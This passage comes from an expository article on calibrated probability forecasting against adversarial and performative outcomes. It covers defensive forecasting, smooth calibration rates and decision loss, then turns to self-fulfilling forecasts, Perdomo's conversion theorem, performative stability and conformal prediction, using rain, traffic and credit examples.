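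| 3 | 45.5% | rain | +0.55 | 0.85 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 48.1% | rain | +0.52 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 60.0% | dry | −0.60 | 0.95 | 0.22 | −0.60 | 1.31 |
| 6 | 52.7% | dry | −0.53 | 0.95 | −0.17 | −0.74 | 1.47 |
| 7 | 48.5% | rain | +0.52 | 1.03 | 0.27 | −0.74 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 52.7% | dry | −0.53 | 1.03 | −0.12 | −0.88 | 1.84 |

On the third morning, for example, the line falls from 0.6 at 40% to −0.5 at 50%, so it crosses zero 0.6/1.1 of the way along, at 45.5%. After eight days Q is 1.84, well below the limit of 8. The ordinary calibration error is 4.3, which is more than 0.5 per day, as the counterexample requires, while the smooth calibration error is about 0.21. Forecaster has made forecasts on both sides of 50% without knowing anything about the rain-maker. Vovk and colleagues argue that the forecasts must converge to 50% when the test functions are arbitrarily narrow.

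The quality of the forecasts depends heavily on the choice of tests. Perdomo and Recht work out the simplest case, a single test that gives every forecast the same weight. The method then announces 0% on the first day, and afterwards 100% if it rained the day before and 0% if it didn't. The sum of all residuals never exceeds 1, so the method does almost perfectly on that test. But against the rain-maker, this Forecaster announces 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% and is completely wrong every day.

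Vovk and colleagues also tried K29 with narrow bell curves on 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, and rose again when the ones began but lingered around 50%. They found each forecast by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times, so the method is easy to run.

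### Hedging with and without randomness

Foster and Hart later named the underlying idea "forecast-hedging" and derived both ordinary and smooth calibration from it. Forecaster chooses today's forecast so that today's residual tends to have the opposite sign from the past residuals at that forecast. In ordinary calibration, the past residuals are totalled separately for each forecast value, and the totals can jump from positive to negative between neighbouring values without being zero anywhere. Forecaster then has to randomize between the two neighbours, as in Foster's two-value method, and the hedge works only on average. In smooth calibration, the total varies continuously with the forecast, so Forecaster can announce the forecast where it crosses zero, and the hedge works every time.

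The two cases also use different theorems, von Neumann's minimax theorem for the random choice of forecast and a fixed-point theorem for the definite one. For rain, the fixed-point theorem is just the fact that a continuous line from positive to negative must cross zero. Because the definite forecast is safe against both outcomes, it remains safe when everyone knows it.

### The √T rate

Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, gives explicit bounds for a refined version called K29*. It adds the term ½K(p, p)(1 − 2p) to Skeptic's bet, which pulls forecasts towards 50%. The reason for this term is the identity

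(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p),

which holds whether y is 0 or 1. The added bet takes care of the second part, so each round contributes p(1 − p), at most 1/4, where K29 had to allow for 1. The final bound on a weighted sum of residuals is half as large.

With the kernel

K(p, q) = ½ min(p, q)² + ½ min(1 − p, 1 − q)² + 5/6,

Vovk's theorem bounds the weighted sum for a test function f by ‖f‖√(T/3), where ‖f‖² is the square of f's average plus the average of its squared slope. For the functions that smooth calibration allows, both parts are at most 1, so ‖f‖ is at most √2. The smooth calibration error after T rounds is therefore at most √(2T/3), or about 0.82√T, for every T. For a million rounds, this bound is about 816, or less than 0.1% per round. Kernels can compare features as well as forecasts, so we can also require Forecaster to do well on, say, west-wind days with forecasts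 near 30%.

*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) achieves the same rate with even simpler bookkeeping. It measures error by calibration distance, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the 100-day alternation, moving every forecast to 50% changes them by a total of 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, so the calibration distance is at most 0.01. The smooth calibration error is at most twice the calibration distance.

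Their method uses an imaginary cheat who must pick two neighbouring values on the grid 0, 1/m, …, 1 in the morning but can see the weather before choosing between them. The cheat picks a pair where it hasn't rained less than forecast at the lower value or more than forecast at the upper one, then forecasts the upper value if it rains and the lower if it stays dry. If it has rained 0.6 days more than forecast at 40% and 0.3 days less than forecast at 50%, rain changes the total at 50% from −0.3 to +0.2, and a dry day changes the total at 40% from 0.6 to 0.2. A new residual never has the same sign as the total it is added to, so no total ever exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the cheat's ordinary calibration error is at most m + 1.

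The real Forecaster keeps the cheat's records and announces either of the two values. Each announcement is at most 1/m away from the cheat's eventual choice, so over T rounds this adds at most T/m to the calibration distance. Setting m = √T gives a calibration distance of at most 2√T + 1, or 2,001 for a million rounds. This choice of m requires knowing T in advance. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) removes that requirement by restarting with double the planned length whenever the game runs longer than planned, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

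For a while nobody knew whether √T was the best possible rate. Fair coin tosses force an ordinary calibration error of that order, but they don't prove that the calibration distance must be as large. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, found that a forecaster can keep the expected calibration distance to the order of (log T)^(3/2) against coin tosses. After more rain than it forecast, this forecaster can announce slightly more than 50%, so that the next residuals are slightly negative on average. Smooth calibration treats these forecasts almost the same as 50%, so the correction adds almost no error. The strongest lower bound Qiao and Zheng could prove was of order T^(1/3).

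Ji and Gu closed the gap in November 2026 with a Nature that makes such corrections expensive. Let R be the sum of all residuals so far. The chance of rain on the next day is

1/2 + R/(4r), with r = √T/3.

In a game of a million rounds, r is about 333, so after 100 too many rainy days the chance of rain is 57.5%. To bring R down, Forecaster has to announce a higher probability, such as 58.5%. A critic can detect this with the gradual weight 1/2 − p. The round adds (0.585 − 0.5) × (0.585 − 0.575) = 0.00085 to the critic's sum on average. Against a fair coin, the same one-percentage-point correction would add only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

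Forecaster can now either let R drift or keep correcting. If R drifts, it may reach r. Nature then stops early, as in Qiao and Valiant's proof, and repeats one outcome, so an error of at least 333 remains at the end. If Forecaster keeps correcting, the critic's sum grows to the order of √T. Ji and Gu prove that the expected smooth calibration error is at least (9/155)√T for every Forecaster, or about 58 in a million rounds. An oblivious Nature can force just as much error by playing the game in advance against Forecaster's average forecasts. Randomizing doesn't help Forecaster here, because the critic's best score against random forecasts is, on average, at least as high as its best score against the average forecasts.

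The order of moves matters a great deal for ordinary calibration, but it does not affect the rate of smooth calibration, because the upper bound holds even when Nature sees the forecast and the lower bound holds even when the outcomes are fixed before the game.

| Error | Nature sees the forecast first | Nature doesn't see the current draw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration error | at least T/2 against the rain-maker | at most of order T^0.663 |
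| Smooth calibration error | order √T | order √T |

### Temperatures, categories and other outcomes

The hedging argument also works when there are more possible outcomes than rain or no rain. In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues extended K29 to outcomes in any bounded region of a space with several dimensions, including events with many categories. Skeptic's bet then assigns an arrow to each possible forecast. A fixed-point theorem guarantees a forecast where the arrow either has zero length or points straight out of the region, and in both cases Skeptic can't gain. The error again grows like √T, multiplied by the diameter of the region.

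Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, go further. In their game the forecast is a whole probability distribution, Nature sees it before choosing the outcome, and the outcome can lie in any compact space, such as a finite list of labels or a bounded interval. The user specifies what counts as an error by a list of numbers π(x, p, y), which must meet three conditions:

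- Its size is bounded, with squared length at most B.
- Its average is zero if the outcome really is drawn from the forecast.
- It changes continuously with the forecast.

Then some method keeps the squared length of the average error at most B/T. The first condition limits the error on any single day. The other two guarantee, through Ky Fan's minimax inequality, that on every day there is a forecast whose error can't add to the accumulated error, whatever Nature does.

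Suppose the temperature always lies between −10 and 30 °C and the error is the forecast's mean minus the actual temperature. The error is never more than 40 degrees, so B is 40² = 1,600. After 10,000 days, the average error is at most √(1,600/10,000) = 0.4 degrees. A user can add entries to the list, such as the error in the forecast's average squared temperature, and control them all at once.

The third condition rules out new forms of the rain-maker's trick. If the test is whether the temperature falls below the forecast's median on half of the days, Nature can wait for the median each day and then set the temperature a hundredth of a degree above it. That test jumps at the median, so it has to be smoothed before the theorem applies.

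The theorem guarantees that a suitable forecast exists, but finding it can be computationally hard. To forecast rain, Forecaster only has to search a single line for a zero. There may be no such shortcut for a distribution over temperatures, and Marx and Kuleshov's general-purpose algorithm, which searches by gradient steps, has weaker guarantees.

### The person with the umbrella

Foster and Hart describe a traveller who hears the chance of rain in an unfamiliar city. If the forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can apply the same rule as at home, such as unpacking the umbrella when the chance is above 70%. Gopalan and Hu state this as a theorem. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, someone who sees only the forecast can do no better than treat it as the true probability, whatever they stand to gain or lose. If the forecasts are only smoothly calibrated, the rain-maker can make it disastrous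 to treat them this way.

Suppose someone minds carrying an umbrella on a dry day exactly as much as getting wet, and so carries one when the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more. During the 100 days of 50.01% and 49.99% forecasts, this person carries the umbrella on all 50 dry days and leaves it at home on all 50 rainy ones. Ignoring the forecasts would have worked better, and carrying the umbrella only when the forecast was below 50% would have worked better still.

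| Rule | Wrong decisions in 100 days |
|---|---|
| Umbrella at 50% or more | 100 |
| Umbrella every day, or never | 50 |
| Umbrella below 50% | 0 |

Gopalan and Hu discuss a measure designed for such cases, the calibration decision loss. It is the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose per round by taking the forecasts at face value instead of reinterpreting them in the best possible way. Here it is 1, the largest possible value, while the smooth calibration error is 0.00005 per round.

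Against this rain-maker, anyone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is 50% or more is wrong every day, whatever Forecaster announces, because Nature knows both the forecast and the cut-off. A randomized method protects everyone, however sharp their cut-offs, when Nature can't see the current draw. Gopalan and Hu credit Hu and Wu with an algorithm that keeps the total decision loss to the order of √T log T.

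People with other cut-offs are also safe from this rain-maker. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 20% carries it every day and needs it half the time, as forecasts near 50% would lead them to expect. But a rain-maker can target any cut-off. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella needlessly is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet is a loss of 0.9, so the right cut-off is 10%. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 10%, and Forecaster announces 10.01% on nine days out of ten and 9.99% on the tenth. The umbrella owner loses 0.1 on each of the nine dry days and 0.9 on the wet one, for a total of 1.8. They would have lost only 0.9 by always carrying the umbrella or by never carrying it.

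Rounding the forecasts doesn't reliably solve the problem, because rounding has sharp boundaries too. If an analyst sorts forecasts into ten equal bins, 49.99% and 50.01% fall on either side of a boundary, and the measured calibration error is close to one half. With eleven bins, both fall into the same bin and the measured error is close to zero.

Foster and Hart reply that people near their cut-off have little reason to respond so sharply. This umbrella owner is indifferent between the two actions at a forecast of 50%, so the owner loses almost nothing by switching gradually from one to the other. If the probability of taking the umbrella rises in a straight line from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at 55%, it is 50.1% on the dry days and 49.9% on the rainy ones. The expected number of wrong decisions in 100 days then drops from 100 to 50.1.

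Responding gradually can raise the chance of a mistake. If the forecast is 52.5% and correct, the best choice is always to take the umbrella, and taking it only 75% of the time raises the chance of a mistake from 47.5% to 48.75%. This is the largest increase possible when the switch happens over a range of ten percentage points. For a range of width h, the increase is at most h/8.

A narrower range reduces this loss but weakens the protection. Let w(p) be the probability of taking the umbrella. The difference between the actual number of mistakes and the number expected if every forecast were correct is a sum of residuals with weights 1 − 2w(p). The slope of these weights is at most 2/h, so with a smooth calibration error of ε per round, the difference is at most 2ε/h per round. The sum of this loss and the bound is smallest when h = 4√ε, where it equals √ε.

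Gopalan and Hu report this pattern in general. A smooth calibration error of ε guarantees only that users who respond gradually lose at most on the order of √ε. An error of 0.0001 per round therefore allows about one extra mistake in 100 decisions, and halving that loss requires cutting the error to a quarter.

Although Forecaster no longer has to hide anything, the protection also requires each user to hide their random choice from the rain-maker. Someone who must make an all-or-nothing decision, such as an official deciding whether to close the schools, can get the same protection by randomly drawing a new cut-off between 45% and 55% each morning and keeping it private until the weather is settled.

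## Calibrated forecasts of events that the forecast influences

Unlike the rain-maker, who changes the weather to prove Forecaster wrong, people who react to real forecasts usually have other aims, and their reactions can be fairly regular. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. Hospitals may offer extra follow-up care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, which keeps some of them from coming back and makes the forecast self-negating. A high predicted chance of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the predicted death and make the forecast self-fulfilling. Both forecasts are performative, meaning that they influence the outcomes they predict.

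If people always react to the same forecast in the same way, we can describe their reaction with a response function g, where g(p) is the probability of the event once Forecaster has published the forecast p. The rain-maker's response function is 1 for forecasts below 50% and 0 for all others. A Forecaster who publishes the same p every time is calibrated in the long run if g(p) = p, so the question is whether such a self-consistent forecast exists and how to find it.

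### Can a public forecast come true?

Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone. A forecast published with authority would change the economic activity it predicted. A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but the public would react to the adjusted forecast too, and so on without end. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani identify this regress as the source of the belief that correct public forecasts might be impossible.

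A forecast that influences an outcome can still be correct after publication if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for prices in 1954, and Herbert Simon showed it for election forecasts the same year. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the argument for a single number between 0 and 1. Let g(p) be the probability of an event after the forecast p is published. Since g(0) can't be below 0 and g(1) can't be above 1, g(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. If g is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast equals the event's probability after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

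Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct public forecast exists in most self-defeating cases. But Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never find the right value. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that, in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

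### Chasing the latest frequency

Suppose a navigation service publishes the chance of a morning traffic jam on a ring road. Drivers who expect a jam choose another route, so the response is self-negating. Let

g(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p,

with values above 1 replaced by 1 and values below 0 replaced by 0. A forecast of 50% is self-consistent because 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5.

The service doesn't know this function. It publishes 60% for a while, observes how often the road jams, and publishes that frequency next. This correction fails here, although it seems reasonable. The table follows the service for six periods, and also shows a second service that adjusts more slowly by publishing the average of all the frequencies observed so far. Every observed frequency equals its probability, to keep chance out of the example.

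| Period | Forecast from latest period | Jams | Forecast from all periods | Jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 35.0% | 72.5% | 35.0% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 16.3% | 53.8% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 16.3% | 100% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 50.1% | 49.8% |

The service that uses only the latest period starts 10 percentage points above the self-consistent forecast. The reaction multiplies this distance by −1.5 each period, so the next three forecasts are 15 points below it, 22.5 above and 33.75 below. The forecasts then alternate between 100% and 0% and are always completely wrong. With the gentler response 0.75 − 0.5p, which is also self-consistent at 50%, the distance would halve each period and be about 0.01 points after ten periods.

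Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the general version, a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues about repeatedly refitting a model to the data that the current model brings about. The sensitivity of the response is the largest ratio of the change in the data distribution to the change in the model. For a single forecast of a yes-or-no event, it is the steepest slope of g. Refitting converges to a unique stable model if the sensitivity is below γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and β measures how much the gradient of the loss changes with the data. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so the limit is 1, and the traffic response exceeds it with a sensitivity of 1.5.

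The patient service does better because each new period moves the average less than the one before. For a single number, Forecaster could also find the crossing by bisection, raising the forecast after too many jams and lowering it after too few. Neither approach is an easy general way to find one stable model with many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding such a model is as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games once the relevant sensitivity is even slightly above 1.

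### When the response jumps

Continuity fails when someone acts on a cut-off. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cut-off, so a student just below it gets help that an almost identical student just above it doesn't. Perdomo and colleagues found a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off in Wisconsin's public schools.

Perdomo gives an example with a small jump. The event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one percentage point less often if the forecast is above 50%, so no single forecast is self-consistent. But Forecaster can toss a coin to choose between 50% and 50.1%. The event then happens 51% of the time after a forecast of 50% and 49.1% of the time after a forecast of 50.1%, so forecasts and outcomes both average 50.05%.

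As with the rain-maker, Forecaster can achieve smooth calibration here but not ordinary calibration. The event's frequency still differs from each of the two forecasts by one point, but the errors have opposite signs, and with gradual weights they cancel to within 0.000005 per round.

Announcing the average of the two forecasts, 50.05%, would not work. The event happens 49.05% of the time after that forecast, so every round would have an expected residual of −0.01. When people see only one of the two forecasts, they respond to that forecast rather than to the average.

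### Perdomo's conversion theorem

Perdomo's theorem of 2025 removes the need to know the response function or to assume that it is continuous. Forecaster starts with an online method that passes a list of tests in the announced-first protocol, such as K29. The method then runs on n rounds of live data:

1. Before each round, it settles on a function f_t that turns features into a forecast.
2. A person with features x_t arrives and receives the forecast p_t = f_t(x_t).
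3. The person, or whoever acts on the forecast, responds, and the outcome y_t follows.
4. The method uses the outcome to choose the next function.

Afterwards, Forecaster keeps all n functions. For each new person, Forecaster picks one of them uniformly at random and announces that function's forecast. Forecaster no longer updates this randomized predictor.

Let R(n) be the online method's limit on the absolute sum of weighted residuals after n rounds, and let k be the number of tests, each with weights between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the live data, the randomized predictor satisfies

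|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ R(n)/n + 4√((log k + log(1/δ))/n)

for every test function c on the list. The expectation is over new people who receive the predictor's forecasts and respond to them, so the predictor is approximately calibrated on the data it causes.

For k tests that are continuous in the forecast, K29 achieves R(n) ≤ √(kn). Take 20 tests and a 5% risk of failure:

| Live rounds n | R(n)/n | Second term | Total |
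|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 9.8% | 14.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.45% | 0.98% | 1.43% |

The error falls in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as when forecasts don't affect outcomes. No method can improve on this rate in general, because even estimates of a coin's bias improve no faster. Richer tests can make the constants much larger. If the tests are decision trees of depth two on 20 yes-or-no features, Perdomo's bound for R(n)/n is 10√(400/n), which is 20% after a million rounds.

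The expectation also averages over everyone, including people to whom a test gives no weight. If a test gives weight to only 5% of people, a total error of 1.43% allows an average residual of almost 29 percentage points among them.

### Why the past functions work for new people

For a given test, the proof compares r_t = c(x_t, p_t)(y_t − p_t), the weighted residual that Forecaster observed in round t, with e_t, the expected weighted residual if f_t makes the forecast for a new person.

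The history before round t determines f_t, so e_t is fixed given that history. The person who arrives in round t is drawn at random from the population, and the outcome follows the response function, so r_t has expectation e_t given the history. The difference r_t − e_t is therefore a surprise in the same sense as in Hart's proof: its mean is zero given the history. A sequence of such differences is called a martingale difference sequence.

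Each difference lies between −2 and 2. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the absolute value of their sum after n rounds is at most √(8n log(2/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rounds and δ = 5%, this bound is about 5,400, or an average of 0.0054 per round. The theorem includes the term log k because all k tests must satisfy such a bound at once.

The online method has kept the sum of the observed r_t small, so the sum of the e_t must be small too. The sum of the e_t divided by n equals the expected weighted residual of the randomized predictor, because that predictor uses each f_t with probability 1/n. Using only the last function would not give the same guarantee, because the online method limits only the sum over all rounds, and the errors of any single function can be large.

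This argument does not require g to be smooth, or Forecaster to learn its shape. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a correct forecast exists if the response is continuous, while Perdomo's procedure finds an approximately calibrated one from observed outcomes alone. Neither result establishes whether the forecast is a good one.

### What the conversion assumes

Extending calibration from past rounds to new people requires assuming that the population stays the same and keeps responding to forecasts in the same way. Calibration on the n live rounds doesn't require these assumptions, because the online method's guarantee holds however Nature chooses the outcomes, even after seeing the forecasts.

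| Condition | Needed for the live rounds? | Needed for the predictor afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes lie in a bounded range | yes | yes |
| Tests are continuous in the forecast (for K29) | yes | yes |
| Features come from a fixed distribution and don't react | no | yes |
| The outcome depends only on the person's features and forecast | no | yes |
| The response doesn't change over time | no | yes |
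| The response is continuous | no | no |

Suppose counsellors can help only 50 students. Whether one student gets help then depends on the forecasts for all the others, so the outcome no longer depends only on that student's own features and forecast. The same condition fails if drivers stop trusting the traffic service after a run of bad forecasts, because their response to a new forecast then depends on how accurate earlier ones were.

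A change in the response over time does as much damage. Suppose the traffic service has collected functions that all forecast close to 50%, and then the city opens a bridge that lowers the response to 0.85 − 1.5p. The self-consistent forecast is now 34%, but the randomized predictor keeps forecasting about 50%, and the road jams on only 10% of mornings. An online method still running would lower its forecasts as the residuals accumulated. Stopping the updates gives Forecaster a fixed predictor, but its guarantee for new people holds only while the response stays the same.

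### When people change their features

Loan applicants who learn how a bank scores them may change their own features, for example by paying off a credit card. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, allow features and outcomes to respond in any way to the deployed model, but they guarantee stability instead of calibration.

A predictor is performatively stable if, on the data that results from deploying it, no other predictor does better. Refitting a stable model to that data gives the same model back. For a single forecast p judged by squared error, stability means g(p) = p, because the best forecast of an event with frequency g(p) is g(p).

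Farina and Perdomo again choose at random among all past models and use a martingale argument, but they compare losses instead of weighted residuals. Regret is the amount by which an online method's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the regret after T rounds is R, the random mixture is on average within R/T of being stable. For a single probability with squared error, refitting to all past data keeps this gap to at most (log T + 1)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds.

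Randomizing among models also avoids the difficulty of finding a single stable one. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses a minimax theorem to prove that approximately stable mixtures of models exist, much as Hart did for calibration. The proof requires convex losses, and without them even approximately stable mixtures sometimes don't exist.

Calibration leads to stability when features don't react. To see why, compare the squared errors of a forecast p and an alternative h(x):

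½(p − y)² − ½(h − y)² = (p − h)(p − y) − ½(p − h)².

The last term can't make the alternative better, so the alternative can do better only if the average of (p − h)(p − y) is positive. That average is the difference between two tests, one with weight p and the other with weight h(x). Perdomo shows that if the predictor passes tests with weights p − ½ and h(x) − ½ to within ε, for every alternative h on a list, then no alternative on the list improves on the predictor by more than 2ε.

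### Prediction sets at a stable point

Prediction sets pose a harder problem than probabilities. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) consider a system that its owner keeps retraining until it settles at a stable predictor f*. They want a set that contains the outcome with probability 1 − α on the data that f* produces. The set must also be informative, meaning that it sometimes excludes a possible outcome.

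Their result depends on the sensitivity L. Changing the predictor by a distance d can change the distribution by at most L × d, measured in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In their lending example, a bank grants loans to applicants who score above a threshold. If receiving a loan changes the probability of default by 20 percentage points, and moving the threshold by 0.01 affects at most 3% of applicants, then L = 0.2 × 0.03 / 0.01 = 0.6. Each applicant's probability of default jumps at the threshold, but the distribution over all applicants changes gradually as the threshold moves.

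Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that once L reaches 1, no method with a finite amount of data can guarantee informative sets with the required coverage in every environment that has a stable predictor. The proof uses two self-fulfilling environments that are almost identical. With 1,000 observations, they could be these:

- In environment A, the event's probability is the forecast plus 0.01 percentage points, up to a maximum of 99.99%.
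- In environment B, it is the forecast minus 0.01 percentage points, down to a minimum of 0.01%.

The only stable forecast is 99.99% in A and 0.01% in B. But for any given forecast, the event's probabilities in A and B differ by at most 0.02 percentage points. If the same random numbers determined the outcomes in both environments, the two records of 1,000 rounds would be identical with a probability of at least 80%. When the records are identical, Forecaster has to announce the same set in both environments. For 90% coverage at the stable point, the set must contain "event" in A and "no event" in B, so the only set that is safe in A and B alike contains both outcomes and is useless. More data doesn't help, since for any number of observations there is a pair of environments whose probabilities differ even less.

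When L is below 1, informative sets are possible, but feedback magnifies errors. Suppose L = 0.9 and the response to a forecast p is either 0.080 + 0.9p or 0.081 + 0.9p. The two responses differ by only 0.001 at every forecast, but their stable points, 0.80 and 0.81, differ by 0.01. To tell the stable points apart, the forecaster has to detect a difference of 0.001 rather than 0.01, which takes about 100 times as much data. In general, feedback multiplies the amount of data needed by about 1/(1 − L)².

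| Sensitivity L | Data needed, compared with L = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 11 times |
| 0.9 | 100 times |

One of their methods achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the loss is smooth and curves strongly enough. It retrains repeatedly, discards the early predictors, averages the parameters of the later ones, deploys the average and then calibrates the sets on fresh data. A simpler method for a finite list of predictors works under weaker conditions on the loss, but the amount of data it needs grows like 1/(1 − L)³.

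The sensitivity measures the strength of the reaction but not its direction, so the threshold is too strict for some self-negating forecasts. The traffic response has L = 1.5, but adding 0.01 to the response would move the self-consistent forecast by only 0.01/2.5 = 0.004, because the drivers' reaction offsets part of the change. In the environments used in the impossibility proof, the reaction reinforces the forecast. A value of L above 1 therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every such environment, but a forecaster who knows that the reaction is self-negating may still do well.

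### Credit scores and simulations

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their method on "Give Me Some Credit", a public dataset from a Kaggle competition. The applicants' data are real, but they simulated how applicants would manipulate them in response to the model, and varied the strength of the manipulation. They compared two methods, both with a coverage target of 90%. The coverage of standard split conformal intervals, calibrated on data from before the manipulation, fell well below 90% as manipulation increased, while their width hardly changed. The method that retrained the model and then calibrated on fresh data kept coverage close to 90% throughout, but its intervals were much wider when manipulation was strong. Because the manipulation was simulated, the experiment doesn't show how strongly real applicants would react.

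A fully simulated experiment tested the 1/(1 − L)² rule for values of L up to 0.7. The researchers looked for the smallest sample at which the miss rate exceeded its 10% target by less than two percentage points. Their fitted formula for this sample size was 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which gives about 200 observations at L = 0, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The constant 97 makes the increase from L = 0 to L = 0.7 about sixfold, instead of the elevenfold increase the rule alone would give.

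### Why the two results don't conflict

Perdomo's theorem holds at any sensitivity, even for responses that jump. Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that this is compatible with an impossibility that begins at L = 1, because calibration is a property of probabilities, while informative coverage requires ruling outcomes out. A forecast of 50% for an event that happens half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no grounds for excluding either outcome from a 90% set.

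If Forecaster publishes 50% every time in their two environments, the event happens 50.01% of the time in A and 49.99% of the time in B. The forecast is calibrated to within 0.01 percentage points in both, and so is almost any other forecast. Perdomo's theorem guarantees approximate calibration on the data that the predictor itself causes, so Forecaster never has to find out which environment it is in. But coverage at the exact stable point depends on knowing the environment, because the two stable points are at opposite ends of the scale.

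The impossibility also applies only at the stable point, which the deployed predictor may never reach. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if a predictor is within a distance ε of the stable one, sets calibrated on fresh data collected under that predictor have coverage of at least 1 − α − Lε at the stable point. With L = 0.5, ε = 0.04 and a 90% target, that is at least 88%. The loss Lε comes entirely from moving to the stable point, so the sets still reach 90% on the deployed predictor's own data, at any sensitivity. A forecaster who stops retraining can therefore still have valid sets, as long as people keep responding in the same way and don't start reacting to the sets themselves.

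## Why a calibrated forecast that shapes events can still be a bad one

Perdomo proved that a forecaster can reach approximate calibration without knowing how people respond to forecasts, but the same article gives an example of calibrated forecasts that are about as inaccurate as forecasts can be. A forecaster who influences an event can make it easier or harder to predict, and calibration does not reward making it easier.

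### Stable and optimal forecasts

Let D(f) be the distribution of features, forecasts and outcomes that results from deploying a predictor f. The predictor is performatively stable, relative to a list of alternatives, if every alternative h on the list satisfies

E_{D(f)}[(y − p)²] ≤ E_{D(f)}[(y − h(x))²].

It is performatively optimal if every h satisfies

E_{D(f)}[(y − p)²] ≤ E_{D(h)}[(y − h(x))²].

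The conditions differ only on the right-hand side, where stability uses h's average loss on the data that f brought about, and optimality uses h's average loss on the data that h itself would bring about. A predictor's average loss on the data it brings about is called its performative risk, so an optimal predictor is one with the lowest performative risk.

A predictor f is stable if it passes Perdomo's tests with weights p − ½ and h(x) − ½ for every alternative h. An analyst can check stability by collecting current data and refitting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because there is never a reason to replace such a model based on the data that result from deploying it. Optimality is harder to check, since data from D(f), the distribution that f brings about, generally contain no information about how another model would do after its own deployment. Perdomo's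 tests use only data from D(f), so they can't establish that f is optimal.

### The worst accuracy available

In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. Tossing a coin to choose between forecasts of 50% and 50.1% therefore gives nearly perfect smooth calibration. A fixed forecast p of at most 50% has an average squared error of p(1 − p) + 0.01(1 − 2p), and a forecast of 1 − p has the same error.

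| Forecast | How often the event happens | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.010 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.098 |
| 30% | 31% | 0.214 |
| 50% or 50.1%, by coin toss | 50.05% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 69% | 0.214 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.010 |

The calibrated forecast's error is within 0.0001 of the largest any forecast can produce. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are 25 times more accurate, even though each differs from the event's frequency by one percentage point.

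Ordinary retraining leads to the bad forecast. A forecaster who starts at 0% sees the event happen 1% of the time, so they publish 1% next, then 2%, and so on. Each forecast is the best possible one for the latest data, yet the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.25 over 50 periods.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner account for this by splitting performative risk into two parts: the new model's loss on current data, which ordinary learning reduces, and the change in that loss when the new model alters the data, which they call steering. If current forecasts are close to 50%, a forecast of 0% has a squared error of about 0.50 on current data, twice that of the current forecast. Publishing it would change the data and lower the error by 0.49, to 0.01. A forecaster who looks only at current data would therefore reject one of the two best forecasts.

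Stability is still the more practical goal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that stability is easier to certify and that the main algorithms for reaching it require only retraining. Many researchers use stability as a proxy for optimality, and the two coincide under certain conditions. But Farina and Perdomo list finding natural settings where they coincide as an open problem.

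Even an optimal forecast can lead to a bad outcome. In Perdomo's example, forecasts of a 0% and a 100% chance that a student will drop out are equally accurate, but one leads almost every student to stay and the other leads almost all of them to leave. Squared error can't distinguish between the two forecasts. Perdomo points out that the loss can include the outcome itself, which requires someone to decide which outcomes are desirable.

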